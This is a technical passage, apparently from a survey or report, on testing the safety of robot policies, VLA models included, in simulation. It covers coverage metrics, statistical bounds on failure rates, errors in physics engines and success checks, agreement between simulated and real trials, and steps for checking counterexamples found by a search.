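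Such tests take considerable work to set up and can require a lot of computing time. Connecting Surrealist to the robot's software took three months, with one researcher spending about 80 per cent of his time on it. In the mobile-robot study, one run of the reinforcement-learning search took 20 to 53 hours on average, depending on the set-up, or 42 to 78 hours when the worker could collect points for repeated near misses.

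Developers also complain that simulations are flaky, meaning that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. In *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020), almost 85 per cent of participants tested in simulation, but many were held back by results they could not reproduce, the effort of building scenes and computing costs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) traces such variation to software running in parallel, randomised algorithms and policies that choose actions partly at random, so classical planners can be affected too. When Wu and colleagues ran selected scenarios 30 times each with a classical planner, the number of collisions caused by the robot varied widely.

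PAL Robotics plans to use the language-model tool on its robots, but its engineers still want a person to check that the generated scenarios are feasible. Feedback also led the search away from some rare but potentially critical situations, which the unguided version sometimes found. Wu and colleagues suggest combining guided and unguided search.

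## What does it mean when no violation is found?

A search that ends without a violation has tried only a tiny part of what could happen. If a scenario has ten variables and each can take ten values, there are ten billion possible scenarios. A competition-sized search of 1,500 rollouts tries 0.000015 per cent of them, and trying them all at one minute each would take one machine 19,000 years. The path of the hand in the bin-picking cell alone has 30 variables.

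In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) say it is an important open question what to conclude when a search finds no violation. They believe falsification will not become part of certification until someone answers it.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage measures how much of the scenario space a set of tests has exercised. It is one way to quantify the "adequate" exploration that Corso and colleagues ask for. According to *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), testers of automated vehicles often use it to decide when to stop testing.

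| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grid coverage | Share of grid cells that contain a tested scenario | Differences within a cell |
| Combination coverage | Share of value pairs (or triples) that occur in some test | Failures that need more values to coincide |
| Dispersion | Distance from the most isolated untested scenario to the nearest test | Whether the gap contains anything likely or dangerous |
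| Trajectory coverage | Share of positions, speeds or paths that occurred during rollouts | What the policy saw at the time |
| Situation coverage | Share of listed conditions, and combinations of them, that occurred | Conditions that nobody listed |

Grid coverage depends on the size of the cells. *RoboVAST* (2026), a system for testing robots in many simulated scenarios, reports the percentage of all valid scenarios that it has run. That percentage would stay near zero on any practical budget if the grid had ten billion cells. Using two values per variable would reduce the grid to 1,024 cells, which 1,500 rollouts could fill, but each cell would then span half the range of every variable.

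Testing every cell of a grid once can still miss failures. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a conventional surgical robot that withdraws a needle from a simulated eye. They divided the needle's possible starting positions into 5,075 cells and saw seven patterns of failure across all their experiments. One test in every cell exposed only three patterns. A genetic search exposed all seven, although its four runs covered an average of only 11.72 per cent of the cells each. The comparison favours the search, which used more than three times as many tests as the grid and started with information about earlier failures. But random testing with as many tests as the search found six patterns while covering about half the cells per run, so repeated tests within a cell evidently matter.

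Combination coverage requires far fewer tests. Ten variables form 45 pairs with 100 value combinations each, and about 120 well-chosen scenarios can include all 4,500 combinations. These scenarios would expose any failure that needs only two values to coincide, such as a fast hand and a heavy bracket. But they contain at most 12 per cent of the 120,000 combinations of three values, and trapping a hand may require a particular hand position, gripper position and moment. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for driving simulators, combines the coverage of single features and selected pairs using adjustable weights, so testers who choose different weights can report different percentages for the same tests.

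Dispersion needs no grid, and it could prove safety if the robustness score were known to change gradually enough between scenarios. For example, if the dispersion is 0.1, every possible scenario lies within 0.1 of a tested one. If the score also never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance, and every tested score is above 0.2, there can be no violation anywhere. But nobody can guarantee that a VLA model's score changes this gradually. Halving the dispersion in ten dimensions also takes roughly 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many tests.

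These three measures describe the tester's inputs, whereas trajectory coverage describes what happened in the simulation. Varied inputs can lead to similar encounters, as Wu and colleagues found with their warehouse activities. In the bin, a tester could record which small cubes of space the hand and the gripper passed through. If some cubes remain empty, it may be unclear whether the tests missed them or the arm never goes there.

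### Situation coverage in a York robot cell

Situation coverage uses conditions that a safety engineer would recognise, such as "the operator is in the cell" and "the arm is moving". *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) builds a grid from conditions such as lighting, obstacles and whether people are present, and removes combinations that cannot occur.

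In *SASSI*, Lesage and Alexander (2021) applied the idea to a simulated cell at the University of York, where a pre-programmed arm moves between a bench and a spot welder. They left out the real cell's safety cage and relied on a sensor that stops the arm when the operator enters. The simulated operator stood still during each run, so the tests varied only the starting positions of the arm and the operator, and whether a speed restriction was on.

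A safety analysis had identified five events to watch for. Three were hazards, such as a collision, and two were unsafe control actions, such as moving the arm while somebody obstructs the cell. Lesage and Alexander broke these events down into simple conditions that can each be true or false. Any two conditions have four possible combinations of values, and pair coverage is the share of these combinations, over all pairs, that occurred in the tests.

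In one comparison, random generation and five guided searches each had 1,000 runs. Every method triggered all five events and covered 75 per cent of the single conditions. Coverage of condition pairs was 54.82 per cent for random generation and between 54.10 and 54.96 per cent for the guided searches, so guidance gave no advantage. The robot cell was probably too dangerous for a useful comparison, since only one of the six methods found any run in which nothing went wrong.

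Some combinations were impossible, such as the operator being at the bench and the welder at once. Lesage and Alexander did not remove them from the total, so the missing 45 per cent includes both impossible situations and possible ones that the tests missed.

The conditions were more useful for sorting the results. In one search, researchers grouped the runs by the highest-ranked hazard and unsafe action in each, which produced six groups. Examples from these groups showed that the arm could reach out of the cell and hit the operator, and that it could hit somebody at the bench without leaving the cell. In other runs, a hazard occurred without any of the listed unsafe actions. This exposed a gap in the safety analysis, which had listed no unsafe action related to the arm's speed.

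### From clean runs to a failure rate

A coverage percentage cannot be converted into a failure rate. To estimate a rate, the tester needs independent runs drawn at random from the conditions of real use. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that all n runs pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

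because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 3,000 clean runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 0.1 per cent. For 99 per cent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why Jiang and colleagues used 4,603 tests per run. Their robot failed many times, so they could not claim the bound.

Tests on real robots are usually far too small to show that violations are rare. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports ten real rollouts per task for each method. When a method failed in all ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate was 0 to 28 per cent. By the same calculation, a robot that touched nobody in ten rollouts might still have a true contact rate as high as 28 per cent.

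To show that a failure happens less than once in a million hours, a tester needs about three million failure-free hours, or 342 years. A thousand simulators running at real-time speed would take 125 days. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining the policy would restart the count, because the earlier hours were run with a different controller.

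### Why search results do not fit the formula

An adaptive search chooses each run based on earlier ones, so its runs are neither independent nor typical of real use. For 1,500 clean search runs, the formula would give a bound of 0.2 per cent, but 1,400 of those runs might be variations of one harmless near miss, much as one of Huck's searches kept returning to a slow part of the robot. The share of failures in a search should not be read as a failure rate either, because it depends on how the scenes are chosen. In the *FATE-VLA* tests, choosing them with a predictor nearly doubled that share for one model. A clean search may well be better evidence than the same number of clean random runs, since it was directed at finding failures, but the formula cannot be used to measure how much better.

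Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous scenarios and correct for having done so. Each run receives a weight:

w = probability of the scenario in real use / probability of the scenario in the test

Suppose that 1 per cent of workers' reaches are along the steel wall of the bin, and the tester uses such reaches in half of 1,000 runs. Each run with such a reach then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 50 of them fail and no other run does, the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1 per cent, although 5 per cent of the runs failed. An ordinary sample of 1,000 runs would have contained about one failure.

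*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses importance sampling to evaluate a learned policy for a four-legged robot that failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. Ordinary sampling would have needed about 280,000 runs to collect 100 failures.

An adaptive search can help choose where to sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) first uses a search to find a region where failures are concentrated, then fixes that region and draws new, independent runs from a mixture of the region and normal use. Because these runs are weighted, they no longer count as simply zero or one, so the 3/n rule does not apply and the paper derives its own bound. For a simulated drone, a million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38 per cent, compared with 1.43 per cent from ordinary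 sampling and a true rate of about 1.37 per cent.

That is a small gain, and the method does worse when no run fails. If half the runs come from the suspected region, the 95 per cent confidence bound is then about 17/n, nearly six times the ordinary bound. Importance sampling is therefore better at measuring failures already located than at ruling out others. It can also miss failure regions, which in a safety test makes the robot look safer than it is. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that an existing adaptive method missed one of three separate failure regions in a test problem, which biased its estimate.

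Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. The tester might simulate 1,000 scenarios from real use and find that a tenth of them have a margin below 0.5 m. The program then makes slightly altered copies of that tenth, keeping their margins below 0.5 m and the mix of scenarios true to real use. If a tenth of these copies have a margin below 0.2 m, and a tenth of the copies made from those violate the limit, the estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Six such steps would reach one in a million, and the tester would only have to estimate a probability of about one in ten at each step.

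This method works only if the margin shrinks gradually before a failure. The force margin stays flat until contact, so the program cannot use it to choose which scenarios to keep. The method can also miss failures that develop suddenly from scenarios with large margins, because the program discards those scenarios in the first step.

### Nobody knows how often people do what

All these estimates depend on how often each kind of behaviour occurs in real use. Nobody has measured well how often workers reach into a bin beside a moving arm, how fast they do it or how often they slip. Dietrich and colleagues assumed distributions for their examples, uniform for a braking car and bell-shaped for the drone. That is reasonable for demonstrating a method, but a claim about a real cell needs measured frequencies. If reaches along the wall made up 5 per cent of all reaches instead of 1 per cent, the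 estimate in the example above would rise from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent with no change to the robot.

Recording people at work would help with common movements, but much less with rare ones. By the 3/n rule, a stumble that never appears in 1,000 recorded reaches could still happen in up to three of every thousand. People also change their habits, and somebody who has worked beside the arm for a month without incident may reach in sooner and closer than in the first week.

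Reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of behaviour is safer. In the example, 10 per cent of the reaches along the wall failed. None of the 500 other reaches did, so the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.6 per cent. An integrator could combine these rates with how often each kind of reach occurs in their own plant, and see that the ordinary reaches need more testing before anyone claims a total failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

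### Safe, unsafe and unknown regions

Some methods use the tested scenarios to draw conclusions about those in between, for example with a Gaussian process, the type of statistical model commonly used in Bayesian optimisation. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) turns the model's predictions into a probability that an untested scenario breaks the limit. A predicted margin of 0.30 m with a standard deviation of 0.10 m gives a probability of about 0.1 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 0.20 m it is 7 per cent. Points with a predicted margin of zero form a level set, the estimated border between safe and unsafe scenarios.

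Pedrielli and colleagues use such models to divide up the whole search space. Their algorithm, Part-X, works as follows:

1. Run some scenarios in each region and fit a separate Gaussian process to their scores.
2. Label the region satisfying if even its lowest plausible score is above zero, and violating if even its highest is below zero.
3. Cut every undecided region into smaller ones and repeat, until all regions have a label, the remaining ones are too small to cut or the budget runs out.

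Part-X estimates how much of the space violates the requirement and maps where the violations lie. It can also analyze the results of another search without any new runs. A tester whose search found no violation could use it to see which regions can be called safe based on those runs and which remain undecided.

Pedrielli and colleagues assume that a scenario always produces the same score and that the score varies continuously within small neighbourhoods. A VLA model that samples its actions breaks the first assumption, and one that switches to a different bracket after a small change in the scene breaks the second. The model fitted to the scores can therefore confidently predict safety while missing a narrow failure region between two tested scenarios. The number of regions is also a problem, since halving each of ten variables just once would give 1,024 regions, and 20 runs in each would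 require more than 20,000 rollouts. The share of the scenario space that violates the requirement is not a failure rate, because some scenarios occur more often than others in use.

Conformal methods do not assume smoothness. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) train a model to predict the robustness score and check its errors on unseen runs. Suppose there are 99 such runs and the 95th smallest error is 0.12 m. A new run drawn in the same way then has at least a 95 per cent probability of scoring within 0.12 m of its prediction. They label a region safe if the whole interval around the prediction is above zero throughout the region, unsafe if the interval is below zero, and unknown if it contains zero. They split unknown regions further. A poor prediction model makes the intervals wider but does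 not invalidate them.

The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so the 5 per cent of misses could all be cases in which a hand is close to the wall. Lower miss rates require many more runs. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets out a rule for choosing the error that needs at least 19 unseen runs for a 5 per cent miss rate and about a million for one in a million. The new runs must also come from the same distribution as the old ones, and a new group of workers or a different bracket could break this condition. The same condition applies in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which uses conformal methods to limit false alarms from a monitor.

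### Exhaustive search of a simpler model

A tester can also check every state of a model if it is abstract enough. Huck's thesis describes a trade-off between exhaustiveness and accuracy. An abstract model leaves out details such as the force of a collision, while a simulator that includes them has too many possible behaviours to test them all. His two-level analysis uses the abstract model to decide what to simulate.

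The abstract model consists of three small diagrams of states and events, one each for the worker, the robot and the safety rule. It is deliberately pessimistic, treating any moment when the worker is in the shared space and the robot is running as a collision. It also contains no timings, so it is always possible for the robot to stop too late. A program then extracts every sequence of events, up to a fixed length, that ends in a collision. In the second stage, the simulated worker performs only the human actions from each sequence, at different speeds and positions, and the simulated robot reacts as it normally would. This shows, for example, whether a light curtain stops the robot in time.

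Huck tested the method on three simulated workplaces with pre-programmed robots:

| Workplace | Possible sequences | Flagged by the abstract model | Confirmed in simulation | Found only by direct search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation with a safety override button | 17,441 | 22 | 22 | 1 |
| Gearbox assembly without safeguards | 366 | 83 | 45 | 11 |
| Gearbox assembly with a light curtain | 366 | 83 | 13 | 0 |

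With 500 simulations per test run, the two-level analysis found more hazardous sequences in all three workplaces than risk-guided tree search or random search. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* reports that extracting the sequences took at most a second, whereas 500 simulations took about half an hour. Building the abstract model takes the most effort, although the models in these tests were small, with at most 161 states.

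The last column shows why an exhaustive search of an abstract model does not prove that the real system is safe. The abstract models had classified those twelve sequences as harmless, in some cases because they omitted possibilities such as pressing a button with an elbow. The 70 flagged sequences that Huck could not confirm in the cell with the light curtain may not be harmless either. The budget allowed only about six simulations of each sequence per test run, and a different walking speed or hand position might have caused a collision.

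Huck suggests starting a tree search from the flagged sequences but letting it explore others, so it could still find hazards missing from the abstract model. He considers the two-level analysis less suitable for systems that contain neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to reduce to a few states and events. For a VLA model, a tester could assume that the arm may go anywhere in the bin at any time. The abstract model would then flag every sequence in which a hand enters the bin, leaving almost as much to search in simulation as before.

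## How well do simulated violations match reality?

The counterexamples, coverage figures and failure rates discussed so far all describe a simulated cell, and the real cell may behave differently. This can lead to two kinds of error. A false alarm is a simulated violation that would not happen on the real robot. It wastes engineers' time and may lead them to slow the arm down unnecessarily, but they may spot the mistake when they investigate. A missed hazard is a violation that can happen on the real robot but not in the simulator. It is far more dangerous because no test fails, so nobody has a reason to look for it.

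The same kind of modelling error can cause missed hazards or false alarms, depending on its direction. If an arm brakes harder in the simulator than in the factory, the tests miss real collisions, and if it brakes more gently, they report collisions that wouldn't happen. Testers who are unsure of a value can therefore choose a pessimistic one, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer hazards.

### Why a search finds the simulator's faults

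A rollout's score is the robot's true margin plus the simulator's error, and an optimiser that searches for low scores cannot separate the two. Suppose that every scenario in the bin-picking cell has a true margin of 0.15 m. If the simulator's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, each run has a 0.13 per cent chance of showing a false violation, and about two in 1,500 runs will show one.

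A guided search does worse than this if the error depends on the scenario. Once the search finds a pose that triggers a fault in the simulator's physics, it tries similar poses because they also score well. Huck's simulated walker exploited a badly designed reward in much the same way when it earned points through repeated near misses.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fault that such a search could exploit. In one simulated run, a robot put a can into a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s and it flew out, although no part of the robot was touching it. The physics engine, PhysX, had calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, and threw the can clear to remove the overlap. Across 99 such events, the calculated overlap was typically about 21 mm. In the 35 runs the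 researchers traced, the two surfaces were actually about 15 mm apart.

The cause was a fixed threshold in the engine's collision detection that mishandled small pieces of thin walls. On five tasks with thin-walled containers or bowls, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained such an event. With a smaller threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before.

These tests involved no people and no search, so they show that exploitable faults exist but not how often an optimiser finds them. In the bin-picking cell, a search for high contact forces or fast-moving objects would probably converge on this fault, because a bracket leaving the tray at 22 m/s would look like a serious danger to the worker.

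### Contact forces

Most robot simulators treat objects as rigid bodies, which cannot deform, so the engine needs an artificial rule for pushing them apart when they overlap. PhysX removes an overlap within one step, up to an adjustable speed limit. MuJoCo, another common engine, treats contact as slightly soft and removes the overlap over several steps. Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket in both engines. The can flew out in 91 per cent of positions in PhysX and 5 per cent in MuJoCo. Making MuJoCo's contacts respond faster, by cutting a time constant from 20 to 8 milliseconds, raised its figure to 42 per cent, so the outcome depended heavily on a software setting.

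The collision model behind the power and force limits shows how much such a setting matters for a hand. Solved for the peak force, it reads

F = v · √( k · m_R·m_H / (m_R + m_H) )

At the same speed and masses, doubling the stiffness k multiplies the force by √2, an increase of about 41 per cent. The bin arm that hits a free hand at 1.0 m/s produces 206 N with the specification's stiffness of 75 N/mm. With 150 N/mm it produces 291 N, which exceeds the 280 N limit and turns a pass into a failure. This failure is a false alarm if 75 N/mm is the correct value. But if the arm strikes a knuckle that is twice as stiff as the specification assumes, a simulator set to 75 N/mm misses a hazard.

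The impact is also very short. In this model, the force peaks 4.3 milliseconds after first contact and returns to zero at 8.6 milliseconds, so an engine with 4-millisecond steps covers the collision in only about two steps. A program that records forces only when the policy issues a new command could miss the peak.

Measurements on real arms show that simple formulas are not accurate enough to decide borderline cases. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two collaborative arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto an impact gauge at different places in the workspace. The force varied by more than 100 per cent and was greater close to the robot's base and at low heights. The ISO/TS 15066 formulas overestimated some forces and underestimated others. A low bin close to the base would be subject to these greater forces.

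Models that include the arm's geometry should do better. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A Virtual Pressure and Force Sensor for Safety Evaluation*, calculate the peak force and pressure that a collision would cause at each point of a planned path. A tester could use such a calculation in place of the engine's contact force. Gingras, St-Jean and Plante (2025), in *Preliminary investigation of the design space of geared magnetorheological actuators*, compared a collision model with measured impacts from two arms and considered it valid for comparing actuator designs. They judged order-of-magnitude precision sufficient for that purpose, but a safety tester may have to distinguish 270 N from 290 N.

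The robot's reaction to contact also matters. Borremans, Crispel and colleagues (2026), in *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox*, point out that a fast controller can lower the impact force, an effect the ISO formula does not account for. In the measurements by Svarny and colleagues, the UR10e never clamped the gauge after hitting it. A simulator that does not model the real arm's collision response might show a hand as trapped when this robot would release it.

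### Soft tissue and clamping

A simulated body that deforms and moves when pushed can reduce these errors if it is calibrated. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a robot that washes a person in bed. The body has a jointed skeleton covered with soft tissue. The researchers calibrated it by pressing a Franka arm into the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin, recording the force at each depth, and adjusting the simulated tissue to match.

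They then ran three controllers on seven tasks, such as touching the forearm or scrubbing the abdomen, with 20 starting positions per task. This benchmark is fixed and does not search for failures. The best controller, in which a language model chose among scripted movements, completed the task in 72.9 per cent of its 140 runs. In only 56.4 per cent of the runs did it also touch the right part of the body and keep the force below a safety limit of 35 N on the arm or 21 N on the abdomen. The VLA model π0.5, used without training for this setting, completed the task in one run and never touched the right part of the body.

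The drop from 72.9 to 56.4 per cent depends strongly on the chosen limit, which is 35 per cent of a published pain threshold. At the full threshold, 72.1 per cent of runs would have passed. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their calibration used a manikin rather than human tissue, reused the forearm's values for the upper arm, and did not measure how the tissue springs back or how much energy it absorbs. They calibrated the body with controlled pushes, so its response to a sudden blow remains untested.

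Clamping is even harder to simulate. In the bin, the motors can keep pressing on trapped fingers after the arm has lost its momentum, so the force depends on the torque limits and on how quickly the controller detects the contact. Pagliarani and colleagues define a force margin for blunt contact, but they treat clamping and contact with sharp tools as needing additional criteria. They also warn that a positive predicted margin can be misleading when the contact conditions are uncertain.

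### Delays and what the robot sees

A small error in the stopping time used in a simulation can make it miss real violations. The bin arm needs a protective separation distance of 1.04 m if it stops in 0.3 seconds. If worn brakes or a heavier load raise the stopping time to 0.4 seconds, the distance grows to 1.25 m. A test that still uses 0.3 seconds will pass gaps between 1.04 m and 1.25 m, which are too small for the slower stop.

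Simulators often pause while the policy calculates its next action, but a real worker's hand keeps moving. If the calculation takes 0.2 seconds, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 0.32 m in that time. The tester can correct this by keeping the simulation running during the calculation.

Rendered camera images differ from real ones, and efforts to close the gap can introduce a bias. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) adjusted the simulator's lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. This may be reasonable for predicting success, but a safety tester who did the same might remove the lighting in which the policy fails to recognise a hand.

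Many simulators also give the controller positions that a real sensor could only estimate. In one *GenPHRI* method, the robot estimates a person's body from a single colour image and carries out a planned washing movement. It reached only 39 per cent of the targets on the person's back and legs, compared with 80 per cent for a trained policy that kept observing the person. The main cause was errors in the estimated depth, which could shift the body's estimated position by several centimetres. Near a hand, an error of that size could determine whether the gripper makes contact. The test must therefore reproduce the sensor's blind spots, for example by hiding the fingers whenever the gripper blocks the camera's view of them.

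### When people move

*GenPHRI* also provides one of the few direct comparisons between simulated and real contact with people. It trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on 12 volunteers. The table shows the average share of targets the robot reached.

| Task | Simulation | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping the back and legs | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching a still forearm | 92% | 79% |
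| Scratching a forearm that moves | 92% | 63% |

The gap was widest when people moved. In the simulator, the forearm shifted by two or three centimetres, but each volunteer chose how far to move. The policy had also trained only on people who kept still.

The gap is hard to interpret because the scoring differed. In simulation, a target counted as a success once the tool came within 2 cm of it, but on a real person the robot had to touch or remove the target. Some simulated successes might have failed under the stricter rule. The comparison also measures task completion, so it does not show whether the simulator would predict excessive force.

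### Errors in the checking program

Even if the physics is right, the program that judges the rollout may be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimAudit, which looks for such errors. A language model compares a task's instruction with the code that decides whether the robot succeeded. It then constructs a situation that the code is expected to misjudge and runs the original code on it. A second model examines images of the scene without access to the code.

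Across 142 tasks from three benchmarks, this procedure found 61 defects in 49 tasks. In 40 of these defects, the check counted an unfinished task as a success, and in the other 21 it rejected a correct result. In one task, the robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The check reported success while the gripper still held the mouse 21 cm above the stand, because it tested only whether the gripper had received the command to open.

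When Song and colleagues repaired the checks and scored the same rollouts again, up to 9.1 per cent of a policy's verdicts changed. The policies' ranking stayed the same, but results on single tasks could drop sharply. One policy's success rate at pressing a bell fell from 95 to 20 per cent.

These were success checks in scenes without people, but a safety check can fail in the same way. If it uses the arm's commanded speed, it will treat the arm as stationary as soon as the stop command arrives, so the search will miss any collision that happens while the arm is still braking. A tester can apply SimAudit's approach by building a few obvious violations by hand, such as a slow arm pinning a finger, and confirming that the check flags each one.

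### Measuring agreement with real robots

Researchers usually judge a simulator by whether it ranks policies in the same order as real trials. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced the SIMPLER environments, uses two measures. The Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation measures how much real success rates differ between policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. It is calculated by finding the largest such difference for each policy and averaging the results over all policies.

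Suppose three policies succeed in 80, 60 and 50 per cent of real trials, and in 70, 40 and 45 per cent of simulated ones. The simulator reverses the order of the last two, whose real success rates differ by 10 percentage points. The values for the three policies are therefore 0, 0.10 and 0.10, which average 0.067. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses the same pair of measures.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 real rollouts of five VLA models. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the simulated and real rollouts rank the models in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

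| Simulator | Changed images | Changed layout | Changed wording | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

After the researchers briefly trained the models on data from REALM, the average correlation rose to 0.88. With only five models, these figures are unstable, since swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90. *H2RBench* (2026) has the same problem with four methods per task, so it pools 16 combinations of method and task.

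The study also found that unfamiliar objects hurt the models' performance most on the real robot, while a changed layout hurt it most in VLA-Arena. A search in VLA-Arena would therefore tend to find layout failures and might miss failures caused by unfamiliar objects, the greater weakness on the real robot.

A simulator that ranks controllers well by success rate may still fail to predict safety violations. In the *MANIGUARD* trials, simulated and real violation rates showed no association. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, the real rate could be, say, three times the simulated rate in every case. A counterexample also concerns a single scenario, and Badithela and colleagues describe predicting the real outcome from a specific starting position as extremely challenging, partly because repeated real trials from the same position can end differently.

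### Combining real and simulated trials

If a tester can afford some real trials, they can use them to correct the simulator's average. The method by Badithela and colleagues, SureSim, runs a small number of scenarios both on the robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation only. In its simpler version, the estimate is

estimate = average of the extra simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

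Suppose that 4 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs break a limit. In 60 paired scenarios, the real robot breaks it six times and the simulated robot three times, a difference of 5 percentage points. Adding this difference to the simulated rate gives a corrected estimate of 9 per cent.

The saving in real trials depends on how closely the paired real and simulated results agree. More simulation reduces the uncertainty in the average simulated result, but not in the average difference between real and simulated results, which comes only from the paired trials. If real and simulated results vary equally, their differences vary less than the real results alone only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. In the 60 paired trials, a real arm picked up various objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The method saved over 25 per cent of the real trials needed for an equally precise estimate when the correlation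 was 0.72, about 20 per cent when it was 0.59, and none when it was −0.05.

SureSim estimates average performance, so it can easily miss rare hazards. If the simulator cannot reproduce a hazard that occurs in one real run in 1,000, there is a 6 per cent chance that the hazard will appear in any of the 60 pairs. The scenarios must also be a random sample from the conditions of use, so counterexamples found by a search cannot be used.

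Badithela and colleagues see video world models as an appealing alternative to physics engines. These learned models predict the camera images that would follow from a robot's actions, and they can create a scene from a text or image prompt. However, they can generate events that would not really happen, and they still do not reliably reproduce real dynamics. Safety limits are also hard to check with these models, because a predicted video does not record forces or distances. A tester would have to estimate these from the images, which vision-language models do poorly.

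### Checking a counterexample

A search may produce dozens of counterexamples, and testing each one on hardware would be slow. It makes sense to begin with the cheapest checks:

1. **Rerun it exactly.** Use the same random numbers and the same recorded commands. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX cannot restore a saved state exactly once objects are touching, so they replay every run from the beginning. This also affects tree search, which relies on saved states.
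2. **Shrink it.** Remove objects, disturbances and unusual movements one at a time for as long as the violation remains. A short scenario is easier to understand and to rebuild.
3. **Vary the physics.** Change the contact stiffness, friction, time step and braking time separately, within the range that measurements allow. If the violation disappears after a tiny change, the score was probably close to the limit or the result of a fault.
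4. **Try a second simulator.** A can that flies out in PhysX and stays put in MuJoCo points to an engine fault. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both engines may share an assumption, such as a rigid hand.
5. **Replay it on the robot.** Put a dummy or a force gauge where the person would be.

In the third step, it helps to make the change just before the suspicious moment, so that everything before it stays identical. Zhou and colleagues did this for 21 failed runs with the can, using the recorded commands. When they limited how fast PhysX could push objects apart, 18 of the runs succeeded. Keeping the limit on throughout new runs altered the task, and in one case success fell from 90 to 50 per cent.

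The tester should rerun a violation in the second simulator in two ways. Replaying the recorded commands shows whether the same movement is dangerous under different physics. Letting the policy respond to the second simulator's images shows whether it would still make that movement. A violation that disappears in one or both tests may still be real, so the tester should dismiss it only after finding the simulation fault that caused it.

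### What a hardware replay can confirm

For the final step, the gauge must yield roughly as a hand does. *A Variable Stiffness System for Impact Analysis in Collaborative Robotics Applications* describes measuring devices that imitate the body's response. Their padding can distort the reading. In the tests for *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a 30 mm layer of foam lowered the measured force by about 20 per cent. A gauge behind such a layer would show 230 N for a real impact of 288 N, which is above the 280 N limit for a free hand.

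A successful replay confirms that this robot, with this software and load, makes the movement and that the gauge reading exceeds the limit. If the policy controls the arm from live images, the replay also rules out the rendering as the sole cause. *RedVLA*'s trials on real arms gave this kind of confirmation for hazards involving objects. A replay with a dummy cannot show whether a worker would put a hand there, how often, or whether the worker would pull away in time.

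A replay without a violation is harder to interpret, because the camera may have been slightly out of place or the policy may have sampled a different action. If 20 replays all pass, the failure probability in that scenario could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

These checks start from violations the simulator has already found, so they can expose false alarms but not missed hazards. Testers should therefore use some of the hardware budget on scenarios that passed in simulation. The most informative ones lie just inside the limit or depend on something the simulator models poorly, such as trapped fingers or a late stop. If the simulator predicts 120 N on a trapped finger and the gauge reads 160 N, the tester has found a violation of the 140 N limit and has reason to distrust every other trapped-contact result near that limit.

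## Do safety layers and retraining remove the failures found?

After confirming a violation, a developer can add a safety layer between the policy and the motors or retrain the policy. In published tests, both remedies reduced violations but rarely eliminated them. The result also depends on whether the tester runs the policy alone or with the safety layer.

### Choosing the system under test

Suppose the arm in the bin-picking cell moves at 1.0 m/s while the worker's hand is 0.90 m away. The policy violates the separation limit when it runs on its own, but not when a working safety function caps the arm's speed at 0.84 m/s for that distance.

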